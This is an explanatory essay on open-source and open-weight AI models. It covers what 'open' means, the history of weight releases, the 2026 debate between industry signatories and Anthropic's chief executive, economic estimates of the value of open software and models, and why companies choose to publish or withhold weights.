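# Open-Source AI: Its Benefits, Its Risks, and Whether the Benefits Last as Models Improve

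## What "open" means in AI, and what the dispute is about

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its developers publish in a form others can run, study, change and share. The name comes from open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter, and which now supports most of the internet. Companies and universities in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf publish large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) in this way or a similar one. Supporters expect the practice to spread the benefits of AI as open software spread the benefits of computing. Critics worry that it gives dangerous abilities to anyone with the hardware to run the models. Both arguments depend a good deal on what a developer publishes.

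### Weights, and the other things a developer can publish

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can produce fluent prose or working code.

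The weights also fit in a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a successor of the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is far beyond what any single consumer graphics card can run.

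The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can use the model only through an app or a paid interface. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights.

Besides the weights, a developer can publish the training data, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and documentation such as logs and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights partway through training. A licence sets out what people may do with the released material. The computer scientist James Landay stresses in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that a company can open or close each of these pieces separately, and can still call the result "open" if it withholds the data and the training code.

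The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to settle what the term means for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To grant these freedoms, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

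That last condition requires information about the data, but in some cases the data itself can stay private. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives a mostly legal reason for this. A hospital may be allowed to train on patient records but not to share them, and copyright law often treats training and resharing differently too. Some people in the field object that outsiders cannot fully reproduce or audit a system without all of its data. The Initiative answers that requiring developers to share all the data would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models that can be trained on freely shareable text.

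Few well-known models meet even this softer standard. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed, including Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2). Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because components were missing or the licence was too restrictive.

OLMo is an example of full openness. Its developers state in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that every model comes with its training data, code, checkpoints and logs. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a larger and newer example, a family of six models that the team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published in November with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. Fully open models can evidently be competitive. In the team's own tests, the largest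 of the six ranks first or second against four open-weight models of its time on most coding and agentic benchmarks (tests of long tasks that a model carries out with tools), though it trails on expert-level science.

Kimi K3 has open weights but does not meet the definition of open source. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists the weights, a technical report and some of the infrastructure code as released, but no training data. The licence would also fail the definition, since Willison quotes a clause requiring any business that sells access to AI models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot correctly calls the model "open-weight" rather than "open source". Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source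 LLM* called it open source before anyone outside the company could download the weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of what people call open-source AI at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day, is open-weight in this sense. A company that releases ordinary software without its source code gives people a program they can run but hardly change, which is close to useless to a programmer. With an AI model, however, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it, meaning continue its training on a small set of new examples, and change its behaviour without ever seeing the original data. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). An open-weight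 release therefore grants, in practice, most of the freedom to modify a system, even though it withholds much of the freedom to study it.

### Anyone can change the model, and nobody can take it back

Nearly every argument for and against openness goes back to two facts about published weights.

Anyone can modify an open model. Anysphere needed no help from Moonshot to turn a general model into a specialized one, and a hospital or a speaker of a neglected language can do the same. But modification can also remove safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, and Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can remove these, sometimes by accident. Other safeguards, such as request filters, monitoring for suspicious patterns and the power to close accounts, operate on the servers of the company running a closed model. They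 don't apply to a copy that someone downloads and runs at home. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to serve and fine-tune that the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

A developer can also release a closed model's weights at any time, but the release is irreversible because other people then have copies. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, already offered K3 from seven providers. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

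In 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. No official could do that to Kimi K3. Whether this counts for or against openness depends on what one fears. Someone worried about a dangerous model would want officials to be able to shut it down. Landay, who tells the story in the Stanford piece, is concerned about the users, who lost a tool overnight in a dispute they had no part in.

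Publishing a model is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later, though the good the model would have done in the meantime is lost. This difference hardly matters for a weak model, since there is little to regret about publishing it.

### From free software to Amazon Ergo

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a free operating system called GNU. The movement he started came to define free software by what users may do with it, and the Open Source Initiative took its four freedoms for AI from that definition.

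For language models, the argument began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months, and in November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People have since cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, and it probably was one. But GPT-2 struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, while Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights and can run a software project, so GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about Kimi K3.

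Meta offered Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online, and Meta could no longer control who had them. Meta published Llama 2 that July and let most businesses use it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then offered. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

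Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published it on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores within a few points of the leading closed models on many tests, ahead on some and well behind on others. The Decoder noted that an independent British test put its hacking ability far below theirs. Open-weight models still trail the best closed models, by months on most measures. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. This time it had removed cybersecurity material from the training data to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A developer has to take this kind of precaution before release because it cannot put a filter on copies that other people run.

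By this point American politicians had noticed that the best open models came from China. On 20 November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price. On 1 December Amazon announced an American alternative, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a licence that lets people modify and resell the model within the limits of an acceptable-use policy. Ergo is therefore another open-weight model that doesn't meet the Initiative's definition, which requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose.

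### The letters of July 2026

Kimi K3 also set off the clearest public exchange between the two sides. Some officials in Washington were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and the industry letter, dated 24 July, was an attempt to prevent it. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that 235 companies had signed by early August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign and published a reply on 27 July.

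The signatories argue that AI can repeat the history of open-source software. With open weights, a startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Rival firms can adapt and serve the same model, which brings costs down. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can also be breached and can fail in ways outsiders never detect. They say a wide community can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. They also argue that defenders against hackers need models comparable to those the attackers use.

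Amodei concedes much of this. In the statement on Anthropic's site, he denies that the company ever sought a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees that they widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Both sides want narrow legal measures against illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without authorization. Both also accept that nobody can recall released weights.

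He rejects the claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants developers to put every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, through mandatory safety tests before release.

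Amodei puts the letter's case a little more strongly than the signatories did. They state flatly that open models "broaden defensive capability" and allow a wide community to develop safeguards, but he adds the word "necessarily" to both claims. On safety as a whole, they wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and they do not quite claim that defenders gain more than attackers. The two sides still disagree, because the signatories want governments to hold off on restrictions as they expect openness to help, while Amodei wants evidence about each capable model first. They also have different dangers in mind. The signatories write about software, where a defender who finds a hole can patch it, and do not mention biology, so each side could be right about its own example.

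The letter has another weakness, which Amodei does not address. Its signatories cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", but people inspect open-source software by reading its source code. An open-weight release instead gives them trillions of numbers and, usually, no training data. Landay, who likes the instinct behind the letter, calls this "open distribution" and says it is not an open model.

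Everyone in this exchange has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, so they earn something whenever a customer runs an open model on their equipment. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that Amazon launched Ergo alongside its own new chip, and that founder Jeff Bezos used the announcement to complain that people were "sleeping on" the company's chip business. DoorDash, another signatory, buys AI rather than selling it, and Uren cites a finding that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (the unit of text providers charge for) than Chinese ones.

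Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei admits that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition and says that was never his aim, though the tighter chip controls he does support would hold back some of the same competitors. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, because they also sell closed models but signed after first abstaining. These interests don't prove any argument wrong, but they are a reason to check each argument against evidence from people with less to gain.

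The ban has not happened. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had so far not restricted Chinese AI companies and were discussing a rule that would make American firms disclose which Chinese models they use.

### A difference between two worlds

"Is open AI good?" is too vague a question to answer. The benefit of a release is a difference between two worlds, one in which the developer publishes the weights and one in which it keeps them. For a model of capability *c*:

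*B*(*c*) = *V*(release, *c*) − *V*(no release, *c*)

Here *V* stands for how well things go overall, across all the years in which copies circulate. The world without the release still contains closed models, older open models, the internet and whatever other developers publish later. The release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could have done with those anyway. Its benefits are counted the same way, though it is easy to apply this rule only where it helps one's own side. If a nearly identical model is already available for download, publishing another adds little danger and little benefit.

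*B* can change sign. A more capable model is more useful both to people who do good with it and to people who mean harm. If the harm grows faster than the good, *B* may be well above zero for GPT-2, Llama and Kimi K3 and still be negative for some later model. We could not tell from a good record so far where that would happen. *B* might also become negative for a model after its release, for example when people find better ways to fine-tune the copies they already hold, and the developer could not then withdraw it.

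The question is whether *B* stays above zero as *c* approaches near-human capability, which is the ability to do most of a skilled person's computer-based work about as reliably as that person. If it doesn't, the next question is at what level of *c*, and for which abilities, *B* falls below zero.

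## What open software and open models have been worth, and who pays for them

### Why a free copy is valuable

Most of the economic case for open-source software is that it saves people from writing the same code again and again. A programmer who needs to encrypt a message, for example, almost always downloads a library, a package of ready-made code that someone else has published. Each extra copy costs the library's author next to nothing, and if ten thousand firms download it, ten thousand teams avoid having to write their own.

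As with open-source software, a developer trains an open-weight model once, and anyone can copy it. But a software library runs at almost no cost on a computer its user already owns, while a large model uses expensive hardware for every answer, so people who download one for free still have to pay to run it.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over its price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, on a single marketplace. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all five charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. DeepSeek customers can switch to a cheaper host and keep the same model, so hosts have to lower their prices towards what the computing costs them.

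These savings fall on the positive side of *B*(*c*), the difference a release makes. Economists have tried to measure them in two studies, one of software and one of models. Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT and the Linux Foundation, worked on both.

### Four billion dollars, or nearly nine trillion

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software has a price of zero, and nobody records the quantity. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper that the Linux Foundation sponsored, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou looked for a substitute for each number.

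*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) uses two sets of scans to measure how much open-source software is used. The first is from the Census II project, which collects lists of the open-source packages inside the products of tens of thousands of firms. Specialist companies compile these lists when they check other firms' products for licence problems and known security holes. The second set, from a company called BuiltWith, covers the code behind nearly nine million websites.

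For the price they asked what each package would cost to write again. They counted its lines of code, converted the count into working hours with a standard formula from software engineering, and multiplied the hours by wages from around the world. If *c*ᵢ is the cost of writing package *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of firms that use it, the two headline results are

supply-side value = Σ *c*ᵢ ≈ 4.15 billion dollars

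demand-side value = Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≈ 8.8 trillion dollars

The supply-side figure is what it would cost to rewrite every widely used package once if they all vanished and programmers shared the new versions. The demand-side figure is what it would cost if nothing were shared and every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses. Both figures use the same cost for each package, so dividing the demand-side figure by the supply-side one gives the average number of firms using a package, weighted by the package's cost. That number is about 2,100, so the 8.8 trillion dollar demand-side figure is roughly four billion dollars' worth of code multiplied by 2,100 firms. Under other assumptions, the supply-side figure ranges from 1.2 to 6.2 billion dollars and the demand-side figure from 2.6 to 13.2 trillion.

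The paper's most quoted claim is that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. It comes from adding $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that firms spent on software in 2020. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that this leaves out an obvious alternative. If a popular free library used by 2,100 firms disappeared, one company would write a replacement and sell it to the rest, instead of each firm writing its own. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the cost in that case at $177 million. Whitacre argues that, on that figure, companies without open source would spend almost nothing extra.

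Whitacre is right that $8.8 trillion is a poor forecast of what firms would spend, but $177 million can't be the whole loss. It is about 4% of what the code would cost to write once, so no company would write it for a single payment of that size, and a seller with no free competitor would have good reason to charge more. Some firms would also do without the software, and some products built on free code would never have existed. The loss lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of about 50,000.

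Other evidence supports the direction of these estimates more than it supports either exact number. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, points out that Hoffmann and colleagues left out operating systems, although an earlier estimate put the cost of recreating Debian alone at one to two billion dollars in 2000. They also seem to have missed web browsers. A study for the European Commission used a different method and estimated that open source added between 65 and 95 billion euros to the European Union's economy in 2018, when companies there invested about one billion euros in it.

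The Decoder's *Study* reports the paper's finding that about 3,000 developers, or 5% of those in the data, account for 96% of the demand-side value. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that firms may overuse the code and underfund its maintainers, which is a security problem as well as an economic one.

### What open models saved people in 2025

Nagle and Yue had an easier task with models, because hosts charge for running them, so prices exist. They took daily records from OpenRouter for May to September 2025, which show how many tokens each model handled and what each host charged. They then matched the models to their scores on several tests, including GPQA (doctoral-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and LM Arena (where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers).

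The open models scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on GPQA, weighted by use. They cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for the closed models, yet they accounted for only about 21% of the tokens and about 4% of the revenue.

It is less clear in practice than in theory how much of the price gap comes from competition between hosts. Open models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is weak (−0.23). Some of the gap may exist because the cheaper models take less computing to run.

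To see what customers were giving up, Nagle and Yue ran a simulation:

1. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that both scored higher and cost less.
2. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's usage over to it. If they didn't, they left its users where they were.
3. They added up the difference in cost, and repeated the exercise with four tests and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models.

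In one example, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on LiveCodeBench, and it cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of two dollars. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Across all the combinations, switching would have cut spending by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied that median to an estimated 35.1 billion dollars of worldwide spending on model access in 2025 to get their main estimate, a saving of 24.8 billion dollars.

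That last step is the weakest, because OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market and the 35.1 billion is itself projected from an estimate of 8.6 billion for the first half of the year. Other ways of sizing the market give savings of up to 48.3 billion. Nagle and Yue rightly call these order-of-magnitude estimates. The saving is also mostly a transfer. Customers would keep 24.8 billion dollars that would otherwise go to the developers of closed models, who use some of that money to train new models.

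The headline figure is also money that nobody actually saved. Nagle and Yue separately calculated what open models were already saving people, based on what their users would have paid for the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. They found savings of between 350 million and 1.23 billion dollars for the year, at most a twentieth of the headline figure. The savings were this low because few people used open models, and many of those who did could have found a cheap closed one.

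Most of the gap between the $8.8 trillion estimate for open software and the $1 billion estimate for open models comes from different assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that each firm would build its own replacement for open software, while Nagle and Yue assumed that each would buy a replacement for open models. If Nagle and Yue had instead assumed that a thousand firms would each spend $100 million training a model, they would have valued open models at $100 billion. That figure is implausible, which is a good reason to be careful with the $8.8 trillion estimate for software.

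The smaller estimate has gaps too, because it leaves out copies that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned versions, and whatever other developers learned from the published models. It also holds the prices of closed models fixed, although competition from cheap open models probably lowers them. Some benefits don't appear in a price per token. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a rescue drone, which needs a model on board because it can't wait for a distant server to respond.

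### Why people pay more for closed models

A customer who pays ten times as much for a model with lower scores may be making a mistake, or may know something the scores don't measure. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations but could not test which of them matter. Some are sensible. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model, or may want a large supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. A closed model might also invent fewer facts, which a multiple-choice science test would not measure. Other explanations are mistakes. Some organisations Nagle and Yue met mistakenly believed that using open models would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept their queries to a foreign model even if they ran it themselves.

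If customers are buying reliability and support, the 24.8 billion "saving" is largely the price of things they want. If they haven't noticed the alternatives, that money is wasted.

There is evidence for the first explanation. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reports that three-quarters of 1,607 executives polled by the consulting firm Capgemini in 2025 preferred proprietary models, and describes support and security as the attraction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who test models for a living, scored Kimi K3 above Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on their own set of tests in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this preference to the tools Anthropic has built around its model, and add that developers can train a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at real work.

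### A year later

By September 2026, open-weight models handled 72% of the traffic on OpenRouter and accounted for 27% of the spending, up from roughly 21% and 4% in the summer of 2025, according to Capgemini figures reported in Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. The price gap had hardly changed, with an open-weight token still costing 87% less than a closed one on average.

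This suggests that part of the reluctance in 2025 was temporary. It doesn't show that customers were mistaken, since the models also improved. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (from the Beijing company Z.ai) can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the service attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because it is designed for switching between models. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI.

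Larger companies seem to be moving in the same direction, though the evidence is mostly about their plans. Capgemini surveyed 500 executives at firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue, and nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. Half would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost. Capgemini makes money by helping companies install AI, so it has an interest in the findings. It may mean more that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers may shift to cheaper options, including open-weight models, since a company selling shares has every reason to sound confident.

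The best-known individual case is Revolut, a British digital bank with about 2,000 engineers. According to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* (2026), some of its engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with little visible return. In April 2026 the bank began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in-house, and it later moved to GLM-5.3. The bank now serves its whole engineering department from 56 Nvidia chips, at a stated cost of 30 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of what it paid before.

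Revolut also claims that its engineers spend 60% less time writing code. That number is hard to interpret, because the bank lifted its limits on AI use when it changed models, and either change could have helped. The 90% saving may exclude cloud services, specialist staff and monitoring, according to Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese*. The bank hasn't made clear whether it owns or rents the chips. It still uses closed models for its hardest tasks and for anything involving images, which GLM can't read, although the headline of TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* claims that Revolut cut out Claude entirely.

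A smaller company would struggle to copy this. When Revolut first installed GLM, the model took about 14 seconds to begin an answer, and the bank's engineers had to bring that down to 1.7 seconds. A firm without such engineers can pay a specialist host instead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That is twice what OpenAI was selling through its API at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because this market changes a lot in five months, but Fireworks is clearly a substantial business.

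Download counts can't fill the gaps in these figures. One download might sit unused on a student's laptop or serve 2,000 engineers at a bank, and the model's developer can't tell which.

### Why companies give models away

Nagle and Yue estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. Volunteers can write a software library in their spare time, but they can't raise that much money. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data, open or closed, came from a company.

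One reason to give a product away is to sell something that goes with it. Google gives phone makers Android and earns money from advertising and its app store. A free model likewise creates demand for the computers that run it, especially if the model is large, because few people own hardware that can hold it. Nvidia publishes a slimmed-down version of GLM-5.2 in a number format that its own chips handle quickly, which helps it sell chips to run a model that Z.ai paid to train. Meta, by contrast, makes its money from advertising, so publishing Llama took little from its sales. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not its business.

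Companies without such a business have to build one around the model. According to Brookings, the open-weight start-ups sell hosting, versions adapted to particular customers, and agents that carry out tasks inside a company. Brookings also says investors have put far less money into these firms than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

Releasing a model can also help a developer that is short of chips, because other firms can run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot had too few chips to meet the demand for Kimi K3, and The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers in July. Eight days later it published the weights, and other companies were serving the model the same day. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement, so it can also ask for a share of what they earn. The extra hardware was probably a welcome side effect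 rather than the reason for the release, since Moonshot had published earlier Kimi models before the shortage and no statement from the company suggests that it released K3 to gain capacity.

Openness is also a cheap way for a company that is behind to get noticed. A developer with few paying customers loses few by giving its model away, and it may gain users, recruits and a reputation. Its free model also puts pressure on the leader's prices. The behavior of two leaders, OpenAI and Google, fits this pattern. Both have published open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but keep their best ones closed.

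Governments have their own motives. The Indian Express calls the open-source approach a defining feature of China's AI strategy, though it is hard to tell how much of this the state arranged and how much suited the companies anyway. The state's role is clearer in Abu Dhabi, whose government founded and funds the university that published K2-Horizon. In the United States, people have so far cited national rivalry mainly to argue for lighter rules. When Meta released an open model in August, Mark Zuckerberg said American developers were falling behind because they face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones do (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

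### When giving a model away stops paying

These motives fit into a simple condition. Once a company has a finished model, it gains financially by publishing the weights if

*G* > *L* + *E*

Here *G* is what the release adds to the company's other business, including reputation and licence fees. *L* is the income the company loses because customers can now get the model elsewhere. *E* is its expected liability, the chance that someone does harm with the model multiplied by the losses the company would then suffer from lawsuits, fines or lost trust.

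The cost of training does not appear here because the company has already spent the money, whether or not it publishes. It matters earlier, when the company decides whether to train the model. A company that plans to publish must expect its gains from the release, plus whatever it can still earn from the model, to cover the cost of training and *E*. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can meet this condition. Part of *G* is reputation, which a start-up can't use to pay its bills, so it may have to sell access to a closed model even if publishing would benefit it more in the long run.

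All three terms change as models become more capable. *G* rises for companies that sell computing, because people use better models more and larger models need more chips. *L* also rises, and for a leader it can become very large. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's yearly revenue at over 65 billion dollars. If Anthropic published its best model and its price fell to the usual level for open models, the company could lose tens of billions of dollars a year, and it has no chip or advertising business to offset the loss. A follower loses much less, particularly if a similar model is already free. A company that uses openness to catch up therefore has less reason to stay open as it succeeds.

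*E* is the hardest to estimate. Open-source licences generally disclaim responsibility for what the software does, but the disclaimer doesn't bind victims of somebody else's misuse, who never accepted the licence. A model that can do little harm creates little liability either way, but *E* should grow as models become able to help with serious crimes. Some developers already act as if it has grown. Moonshot's precaution with the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, presumably made the model less useful. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent directors will get the power to approve its safety criteria for releases.

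Because *E* covers only the harm that comes back to the company, the condition also leaves out the harm done to everyone else, which *B*(*c*) has to include. *G* similarly excludes most of what users gain. A company can therefore be acting sensibly in its own interest when it publishes a model that does more harm than good, or when it holds back one that would have done a great deal of good.

Meta became known for open models with Llama. After it reorganised its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, it returned to closed models, including its flagship, Muse Spark. It changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when it published an open model, Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights, small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics card, under a permissive licence.

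Glimmer fits the condition well, because a small model that runs on people's own laptops takes little away from what Meta might earn with a large one. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* quotes Zuckerberg on the dangers of leaving superintelligence to a few companies, and reports his promise the same day that Meta would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its best model at the time. That promise is the real test, because keeping it would cost Meta much more than releasing Glimmer did.

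Alibaba's change was faster. In July it announced Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, and said it would publish them. On November 11 it offered a preview of the next model, Qwen4-Max, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Five days later it began selling Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens, without publishing the weights. Alibaba had long given away its smaller models and sold its largest. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, the first Max-class model whose weights Alibaba had promised to publish, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). Qwen4-Max was therefore less of a break with the past than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, which contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships.

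Even so, Alibaba doesn't fit neatly with the idea that cloud companies will keep paying for open models. It runs a large cloud business and should gain when people use more AI. But once the weights are public, any competing cloud can host them, and Alibaba earns only from customers who choose its own cloud. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge everyone who uses it. Nvidia has less to worry about, since many of those competing clouds run on its chips. Timing may also have mattered. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 only days before Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, and a company has less to lose by giving a model away when a rival is about to do the same. But Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max went on sale, and this time Alibaba did not follow. Nobody outside the company can see its *G*, *L* and *E*, so outsiders can easily explain either decision afterwards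 but will find the next one much harder to predict.

### Has openness been consistently valuable?

Open-source software has very likely been good for the world on average, even if it is worth only a small fraction of the $8.8 trillion estimate. The measured savings from open models are much smaller, but they were growing quickly in 2026, and the measurements leave a lot out.

Open software can be valuable on average without being consistently valuable. If 5% of developers produce 96% of its value, most projects are worth very little to anyone but their developers, and we can't tell from the total whether a particular release did good. Open models seem to follow the same pattern, with a few families accounting for most of the use.

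Both studies also count only what users save, and leave out the damage from security holes in shared libraries or fraud committed with downloaded models. Their estimates therefore can't be evidence that the benefits exceed the harm. Leaving out harm was reasonable for two papers about economic benefits, and the harm from models so far may well be small by comparison. The benefits are also uneven. Revolut could assign engineers to make GLM fast, while a small shop has to wait for someone to sell it a finished product, and the programmer who maintains a crucial library may get nothing.

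The bigger difficulty is predicting the future from this record. A good software library stays useful for years after its author has stopped working on it, and volunteers can keep it up to date. Nobody can take back published weights, but better models overtake them within months, so somebody has to pay for a new training run each time to keep the benefit coming. Other contributors can carry on from the existing code when the main sponsor of an ordinary software project leaves. If Alibaba stops publishing its largest models, outside developers can still improve the last one it released, but they won't have Alibaba's budget for training new ones.

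So far, when one company has stopped releasing open models, others have continued to release them. When Meta turned to closed models, Chinese developers were already publishing open models better than Llama. In the month when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro and the team in Abu Dhabi published K2-Horizon, and Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December. Some company that was behind, or that had chips to sell, has always gained more by giving its model away than by trying to sell it. Whether this continues depends on how many such companies can still afford to train a model close to the frontier, and on how much liability they will accept for publishing it.

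## Whether outside inspection makes systems safer

The July letter cited open-source software as proof that openness can make systems more secure. Programmers have argued about that claim for decades, and the evidence is more mixed than the letter suggests.

### Many readers, and locks with a public design

Linux, a free operating system, puzzled software engineers in the 1990s because it could run for months without crashing, even though several thousand part-time programmers around the world had written it with little central planning. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) explained this with a slogan: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another who has different tools and habits. People who use a program in different ways also run into different bugs, and they can look for them at the same time with little coordination.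 Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

Raymond had bugs of every kind in mind, but security holes are easier to miss than most. A user who runs into a crash has a reason to report it, while a security hole can sit in the code for years without bothering anyone until somebody looks for it.

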